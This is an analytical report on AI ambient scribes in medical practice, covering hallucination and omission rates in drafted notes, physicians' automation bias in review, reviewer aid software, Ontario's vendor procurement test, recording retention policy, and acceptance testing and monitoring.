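Using a scribe may also weaken clinicians' memory of the visit, which they need to check the draft. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area, and five reported poorer recall of their patients. One suspected that they had remembered details because they wrote the notes themselves. Another worried about forgetting necessary corrections by the end of the day. A third described finding a statement in a draft and not knowing whether the patient had said it or the scribe had made it up: "I guess it could be 50/50." In *The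 Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), an evaluation in England, a few users likewise found that the automated summaries did not remind them of the consultation the way their own notes did.

These are impressions from interviews, and neither study tested memory or compared reviewing notes promptly with reviewing them later. Physicians in the dictation audit by Zhou and colleagues often signed notes long after dictating them, but they had at least composed the text themselves.

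### The pilot at UC Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives the fullest account of how physicians judge and edit AI scribes' drafts in ordinary practice. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used a scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes. They rated 356 of the drafts on a short form covering four kinds of error and how much harm each could cause, on a scale from 0 to 5, if nobody corrected it.

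| Type of error | Drafts affected | Severity 1–3 | Severity 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

An accidental inclusion is something from the visit that does not belong in the note or that the scribe attributed to the wrong person. Omissions were the most common error, but physicians gave one of the top two severity ratings to 22% of hallucinations and 11% of omissions. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error with one of those ratings. These errors included a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it and an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan.

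The physicians rated their own patients' drafts, typically about four hours after the visit, and the form did not require them to check a recording or transcript. The rates therefore cover only the errors that a physician noticed when asked to look for them. They also seem to leave out errors rated 0, although one example at that level, advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave, is a fabrication. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, so the sample may not represent all 7,545 notes.

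#### Edited and unedited notes

The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians could have read many of the 143 notes carefully and found nothing to fix, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The 14.9% is therefore not necessarily the share of notes they signed without looking, though Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, comes close to reading it that way. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small test with 24 cases, three physicians changed about 8% of the AI's text but saved no time, because they still verified all of it.

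If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited notes as in the rated drafts, seven or eight of the unedited notes would contain one. The real number is probably lower, because a physician who spots a serious error will usually edit the note. Taylor did not link the editing figures to the quality ratings, so the pilot data cannot show how many unedited notes contained serious errors.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of quality because clinicians may heavily edit drafts they consider good. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the notes for which figures exist, presumably to adapt the text to their own style or add detail that their specialty expects.

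But many edits do correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians' changes to drafts from 200 consultations. They most often edited orders such as lab tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%), and much less often terminology (11.6%) or language style (7.2%). This is good evidence for the last premise of the sign-off argument, that clinicians correct the errors they notice, but a study of edits cannot count the errors they didn't notice.

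### Twenty physicians and four wrong replies

Measuring what reviewers miss requires drafts with known errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four replies contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

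PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch errors in four AI-drafted replies. At least 13 physicians (65%) missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited, so at least four in each case must have edited the reply and still left the error in. Whether a physician edited a note therefore doesn't prove how thoroughly they checked it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

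The exact figures don't apply to clinical notes. Checking a reply means judging whether the medical advice is right, while checking a note mostly means comparing it with what happened. The physicians had never met these patients, whereas a clinician reviewing a note can remember things that contradict it. But the physicians could see the patient's whole message, which was far shorter than a consultation. The experiment also had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so some physicians might have missed the child's ketoacidosis even without a misleading AI draft.

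In note review, too, a qualified reader can approve a fluent text with a dangerous error in it while feeling well served by the software. The reply about the child is the closest parallel to a flawed note, because it looked wrong only if the reader thought about what it left out. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person adopts output that is wrong, as when a doctor signs a note with an invented aspirin allergy. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor doesn't notice that an allergy was left out of the note because the checking software raised no alert.

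Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown to them. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and the more experienced ones relied on it less.

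Those experts reached their own answers before they saw the AI's. A clinician using an AI scribe sees the finished draft first, so the 7% figure may understate the risk for clinical notes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

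Serious errors appeared in 5.3% of the scribe's drafts in the UC Davis pilot, which makes them rarer than the errors in these tests. The mammogram experiment had wrong suggestions in 30% of its later cases, and 22% of the patient messages came with a flawed reply. Biro and colleagues point out that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable, so reviewers might miss an even larger share of errors in a clinic. But a clinician responsible for a real patient may be more careful than a volunteer in an experiment. None of the three experiments compared rare errors with common ones, so the size of either effect is unknown.

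People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A clinician who no longer has the recording, and whose memory of the visit has faded, has few ways to check a plausible sentence.

### Aids for the reviewer

If clinicians miss errors because checking is hard, better tools might help. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (2026) describes an interface where a clinician clicks a sentence in a summary of a patient's records to see the passage that supports it. Clinicians found it intuitive, but the study tested usability and did not measure whether they caught more errors. A scribe could link each sentence of a draft to the transcript or audio in the same way. The links would be of little use for finding omissions, as with any check that starts from the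 draft's own statements.

Making an answer easier to check can also make it more persuasive. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Highlighting the supporting facts cut the time they needed by nearly 25%, but it also tended to make them believe the answers were correct. Clinicians might therefore sign a highlighted draft faster without checking it any better.

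Marking uncertain passages has a similar problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on where to display a model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but no better at detecting its errors. Marking it on the relations between statements made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Neither experiment involved clinicians reviewing notes, but both are reasons to test such features before assuming they help.

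In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested review software with clinicians. The software marks sentences in a summary that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that seem important but are missing from the summary. It sets its thresholds using methods related to conformal prediction, to limit the share of errors that go unmarked. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of visit notes and hospital summaries, about half of them with the software's marks. GPT-5 had already determined which facts were missing.

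| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the software marked | – | 56.7% |
| Omissions that either one found | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The increase to 79.0% counts every omission that the software marked, even if the clinician ignored the mark, so it is less impressive than it looks. The share of omissions that clinicians themselves highlighted rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had marked them, and an automated comparison found that editing improved the summaries by similar amounts with and without the marks. The software therefore showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no clear evidence that it led to better summaries.

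The software can also mark so many sentences that the marks aren't useful. In the main tests, it marked 29% of the sentences in doctor–patient conversations as possible omissions, and 62% to 72% in three collections of longer documents.

A narrower check might be more practical. Four of Taylor's seven examples of the two highest severity levels involve medicines, so a clinician with only a minute could start by comparing the drugs, doses and allergies in the draft with the patient's existing lists. None of these experiments tested such a check, and it would not have caught the undocumented CT scan, another of the seven examples. It would, however, stay useful as the software changes. Atiku cites a test in South West England which found that suppliers' accuracy varied as they updated their algorithms, so a clinician's experience of where one scribe goes wrong may soon be out of date.

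### The errors that remain

The share of signed notes that still contain a serious error depends on how often drafts contain one and how many of these errors each check misses:

$$R = q \times m_1 \times m_2$$

Here $q$ is the share of drafts with a serious error, $m_1$ is the share of those errors that the first check misses, and $m_2$ is the share of the remaining errors that the second check misses. The formula assumes at most one serious error per draft.

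If physicians were the only check and missed serious errors in notes as often as they missed errors in the message experiment, the UC Davis rate would imply missed serious errors in $0.053 \times 0.666$, or about 3.5%, of signed notes, which is roughly 270 of 7,545. The same calculation using the 31.3% of notes in which Fox and colleagues verified an error of any severity gives about 21%. Neither result is a forecast, because the two factors come from different tasks and different kinds of error. The UC Davis physicians had also, by definition, noticed the errors counted in the 5.3%. The calculation is still a useful reply to anyone who assumes that physicians miss no errors in the notes they sign.

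The number of errors that get past both checking software and clinicians depends on how much their misses overlap. The usual mistake is to measure each check separately and multiply the miss rates, which ignores this overlap. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors. Tested separately, the software misses 20 of them (40%) and clinicians miss 25 (50%). Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 20%, or ten errors left in the signed notes, but the true number could be different.

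| Relation between the two checks | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| Clinicians catch everything that the software misses | 0 |
| The misses are unrelated | 10 |
| Clinicians miss everything that the software misses | 20 |

The last row is closer to what we would expect if both checks miss the same errors, such as those that read normally or came from a plausible mistake in the transcript. The dictation audit counted the errors left after each stage, so its results already reflect any overlap.

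In the reviews by Bedi and colleagues, the software and the clinicians missed moderately overlapping sets of omissions. The software missed 43.3% of the omissions, and the clinicians, who could see its marks on screen, missed 39.7%. Both missed 21.0%, compared with the 17.2% expected if their misses were unrelated. These averages imply that clinicians highlighted about two-thirds of the omissions that the software marked and about half of those it did not. Some omissions may be easier for everyone to find, or the marks may have drawn the clinicians' attention to particular sentences.

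A clinician who knows that software has already screened the draft may read the unmarked passages less carefully, which raises $m_2$ above the rate measured without the software. Adding the software would then remove fewer errors than its own test results suggest, and a poor checker could leave more errors than clinician review alone.

A second check is most valuable when it draws on different information from the first. Patients who can read their notes are a promising example, because they know facts such as whether they have diabetes without relying on the note. They are less able to judge an examination finding or a drug dose, and they usually see the note only after the clinician has signed it. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a patient who found errors in AI-written notes while dealing with a short-term disability claim. Other clinicians had already copied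 the errors into later notes, so correcting the original would not have been enough.

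## Procurement, testing and record-keeping

A doctor who finds an invented allergy in a draft note can delete it, but she can't tell from one note whether the AI scribe makes this mistake once in ten consultations or once in ten thousand. A hospital or health service can find out by testing a product before buying it and checking samples of notes once staff are using it. It can also keep the recordings needed for those checks and withdraw the product if the results are poor.

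### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Since April 2025, health professionals in Ontario have been able to buy scribes from a list of vendors approved by Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, describes how the agency chose the vendors. Vendors first declared that they met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then gave each vendor the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals from two health organisations that advised on the purchase judged the resulting notes.

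All 20 vendors that won approval had submitted notes with errors.

| Error | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |
| Mental-health issues missing or incomplete in both tests | 6 |

The invented content included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned. One statement, "no masses found", is the kind of normal finding that a template can prompt a model to add.

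Two recordings are too few to separate good products from bad ones. If all 20 products were equally likely to fabricate, with probability $p$ per note, then nine failures out of 20 imply

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 0.45 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx 0.26$$

A product that invents something in 26% of its notes has a 55% chance of inventing nothing in a test of two recordings. The 11 products that invented nothing may therefore be no better than the nine that did.

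The test results also had little influence on which vendors won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario, including its ownership and headquarters location, was worth 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy. A vendor with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else, while one that scored zero for accuracy could lose another 139 points and still pass. Approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a typical one would have passed without any accuracy points.

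Vendors also produced the notes offline and returned them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, though the Auditor General did not report that anyone cheated. At a fabrication rate of 26%, three attempts would all contain a fabrication less than 2% of the time if the runs were independent.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy more weight, setting minimum scores and requiring live demonstrations. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, which it considers appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, citing only security and privacy as the reason, and said it would consider live demonstrations.

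#### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose in testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes him as saying this was "not actually in operational use with doctors".

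The first point is true but not very reassuring. Testing a product before purchase is meant to predict how it will behave in use, and Supply Ontario later approved all 20 of these vendors. The second point depends on clinicians catching the errors, and the experiments on review give little reason to assume they catch nearly all of them.

Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, makes a better objection. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), he says that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. They probably have, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Ontario test, and the August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues still found many errors in three commercial products. If the software changes this quickly, a single test at the time of purchase isn't enough.

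A later national programme did include live demonstrations. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes how Canada Health Infoway funded one-year licences for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, after an advisory group helped test the vendors. The programme has since covered more than 11.5 million consultations. About 90% of clinicians rated the scribe valuable, and roughly three-quarters reported saving time. The published summary gives no error rate, so it is unclear whether the more demanding selection led to more accurate notes.

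### Keeping or deleting the recording

To monitor a scribe after purchase, buyers need something to compare its notes with. In *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press investigation, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported that Nabla erased the audio used to produce its notes, citing "data safety reasons". More than 30,000 clinicians at 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based scribe, which the company estimated had transcribed 7 million visits.

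Nabla knew that Whisper could fabricate text and said it was working to reduce the problem. But once the audio was gone, no hospital could measure how well that had worked in its own consultations. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." The transcript can't replace the audio, because it contains whatever Whisper invented.

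The investigation describes Nabla's practice in 2024, which may have changed. The GAO's 2026 report indicates that some scribes may still not store recordings or transcripts.

Privacy is a serious reason to delete recordings. A recording contains everything the patient said, including remarks about other people that a doctor would leave out of the note. It can also reach people who should not hear it. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Fear of such leaks may lead patients to refuse to be recorded. Burke and Schellmann interviewed a California legislator who would not let her child's health network share audio of an appointment with technology companies.

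However, deletion removes evidence that could help the patient. According to NHS England, people have a right to copies of any recordings and transcripts that an organisation holds about them, and the organisation should pause deletion when it receives a request. Software that erases the recording at sign-off will usually do so before the patient has seen the note and found something to dispute.

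A health service can choose a policy between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

| Policy | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete audio and transcript at sign-off | Best protection of privacy | No later check against what people said |
| Keep only the transcript | Finding errors made in drafting | Misses text that the recogniser invented |
| Keep all audio for a short period, such as 30 days | Settling disputes raised in that period | A large store of sensitive recordings |
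| Keep a random 1% of recordings for audit | Estimating the error rate | Rarely helps with an individual complaint |

Keeping a sample of recordings seems the best minimum. If 5% of a hospital's signed notes contained a serious error, an audit of 1,000 sampled recordings and their notes would usually estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, provided the auditors found the errors. The hospital should choose the recordings at random and not tell clinicians which ones, since they might check those notes more carefully.

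English guidance does not rule out keeping a sample of recordings, but in NHS England's suggested script, clinicians promise patients that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". An organisation that keeps a sample would have to tell patients that it does.

### Rules and guidance

The Auditor General of Ontario pointed to England as a better model, because the NHS told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. That comparison has been out of date since July 2026, when Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance under which many scribes are not medical devices. The table combines the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) with the current NHS guidance.

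| | Only transcribes or summarises, for a clinician to review | Also suggests diagnoses or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | No | Yes |
| NHS safety assessment | Required | Required |
| Duty under device law to report serious incidents to the regulator | No | Yes, for the manufacturer |
| Certification by an outside body | No | Required from Class IIa upwards |

Whether a scribe is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends and claims, so two identical scribes can be classified differently if one vendor advertises that its product "improves patient outcomes". A scribe that offers to suggest diagnoses is a device, but occasionally inventing a diagnosis while summarising does not make a scribe one. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce that risk through design before relying on warnings.

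Class I devices never needed certification by an outside body, so the exemption removes less protection than it might seem to. The most important protection lost is probably the manufacturer's legal duty to report serious incidents. The exemption also makes clinician review more important, since in all of the regulator's examples of exempt scribes, a clinician reviews the output.

The NHS requirements apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. The supplier has to assess the product's clinical safety under the DCB0129 standard. The organisation using it has to meet DCB0160, which involves a safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough for its setting), a hazard log and a monitoring plan. NHS England also tells organisations to audit notes, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and report safety concerns through their local incident systems. The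 rules also apply to pilots, which can last up to four months.

None of this sets a maximum error rate, which is left to the buyer. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England only checks that their evidence is complete. The registry states that all assurance rests with the local organisation. In the United States, the Joint Commission is more specific about how much to audit. It advises checking a random 1% of documents made with speech recognition, and a hospital could apply this to scribes.

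#### Whether organisations comply

Many NHS organisations do not appear to follow the safety standards. Oskrochi (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations about their digital health tools. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 178 gave usable data on 14,747 deployments, of which more than 10,000 had no documented safety assurance. In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools were fully assured. Compliance is a legal requirement, but according to a later analysis summarised by BMJ Group, nobody routinely monitors or enforces it.

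These figures cover every kind of digital tool, so the rate for scribes could be better or worse. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes that the study also left out primary care, so it does not cover scribes in general practice. The study measured paperwork, which does not prove whether a tool is safe or its notes are accurate, and did not compare error rates between assured and unassured products.

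#### Compulsory sign-off

Ontario's doctors received guidelines on reviewing notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had reviewed each one. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it is feasible. NHS England requires users to check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but does not specify the timeframe.

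No published study seems to have measured whether compulsory confirmation reduces errors. A confirmation button records who took responsibility for the note, but a hurried doctor can click it without reading anything. The record would be more informative if the software also logged how long the draft was open. If a clinician regularly signs 400-word notes after five seconds, the organisation knows that the clinician isn't reviewing them.

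### An acceptance test

Buyers use an acceptance test to decide whether a product is good enough to buy. The buyer should write the scripts, keep the recordings secret and do the testing itself, using the microphones, templates and settings its clinicians will use. The scripts should focus on situations where scribes are known to fail.

| Situation | Correct result | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
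| A minute of silence during an examination | No text for the silence | A sign-off phrase or an invented finding |
| The patient shakes their head when asked about chest pain | No spoken answer recorded | "Yes" or "yeah" |
| A long pause, then a faint "yes" to a question about allergies | The "yes" and the allergy that follows | A missing reply |
| Someone nearby mentions taking metformin | No metformin in the note | Metformin on the medicines list |
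| A telephone call about a rash | The patient's description, with no examination | Examination findings |
| The doctor proposes a splint, then chooses a brace | The brace only | The splint recorded as applied |
| The doctor plans a heart tracing | A planned test | A completed test |
| The patient forgets the name of a tablet | An unnamed tablet | A plausible drug and dose |

The telephone script should be read over a real phone line, because speech sounds different there than in a consulting room. NHS England suggests asking suppliers whether their product works with telephone systems, and this recording would test their answer.

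The actors should also talk as doctors ordinarily do. Physicians told Glauser that they improve the scribe's accuracy by repeating key details, spelling out drug names or giving both the brand and generic names. If every doctor in a test did this, the results would overstate how well the scribe works for those who don't.

The buyer should fix the scoring rules before seeing any notes, because the strictness of the review can change the result more than the choice of product. It should count fabrications and omissions on the same notes, and set a separate limit for serious errors. If a product makes no serious errors in $n$ notes, the highest error rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is given by

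$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

| Notes without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If eight pairs of speakers with different accents and voices each performed the eight situations above, the test would produce 64 notes. A hospital could manage that, and a national body testing on behalf of many hospitals could do so more easily. The formula assumes that errors occur independently, and the result applies only to consultations like those in the test. The scripts are deliberately difficult, so a product that fails some of them may do better in an ordinary clinic.

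### Monitoring and withdrawal

After the acceptance test, a short pilot with retained audio can show how the product performs with real patients. Regular audits can then detect deterioration, though not quickly. Suppose 2% of signed notes normally contain a serious error, and a hospital audits 100 notes a month and investigates if it finds six or more. Even if the error rate stayed at 2%, about 2% of months would trigger an investigation by chance. If the rate tripled to 6%, the audit would have only about a 56% chance of detecting the change in the first month and about an 80% chance within two months.

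A faster check is to run the secret recordings through the product again whenever the vendor changes the model. The buyer's contract needs to require the vendor to announce such changes. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders sent jointly with the regulator, asks for contracts that let organisations audit compliance and address poor performance, including when the AI model is updated. A buyer could go further and specify in the contract which results would let it suspend the product, such as any invented allergy in the repeat test.

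Errors in notes drafted by an ambient scribe remain after the product is withdrawn. To find them, the organisation needs to know which notes the scribe drafted and with which software version. NHS England considers it good practice to state in the output that an ambient scribe helped to produce it, and adding the version number would take little effort. Keeping the unedited draft would also let the organisation compare it with the signed note to see whether the software or the clinician introduced an error. If a hospital learned that one version had been inventing aspirin allergies, it could search the notes drafted by that version for aspirin allergies and check them with the patients.
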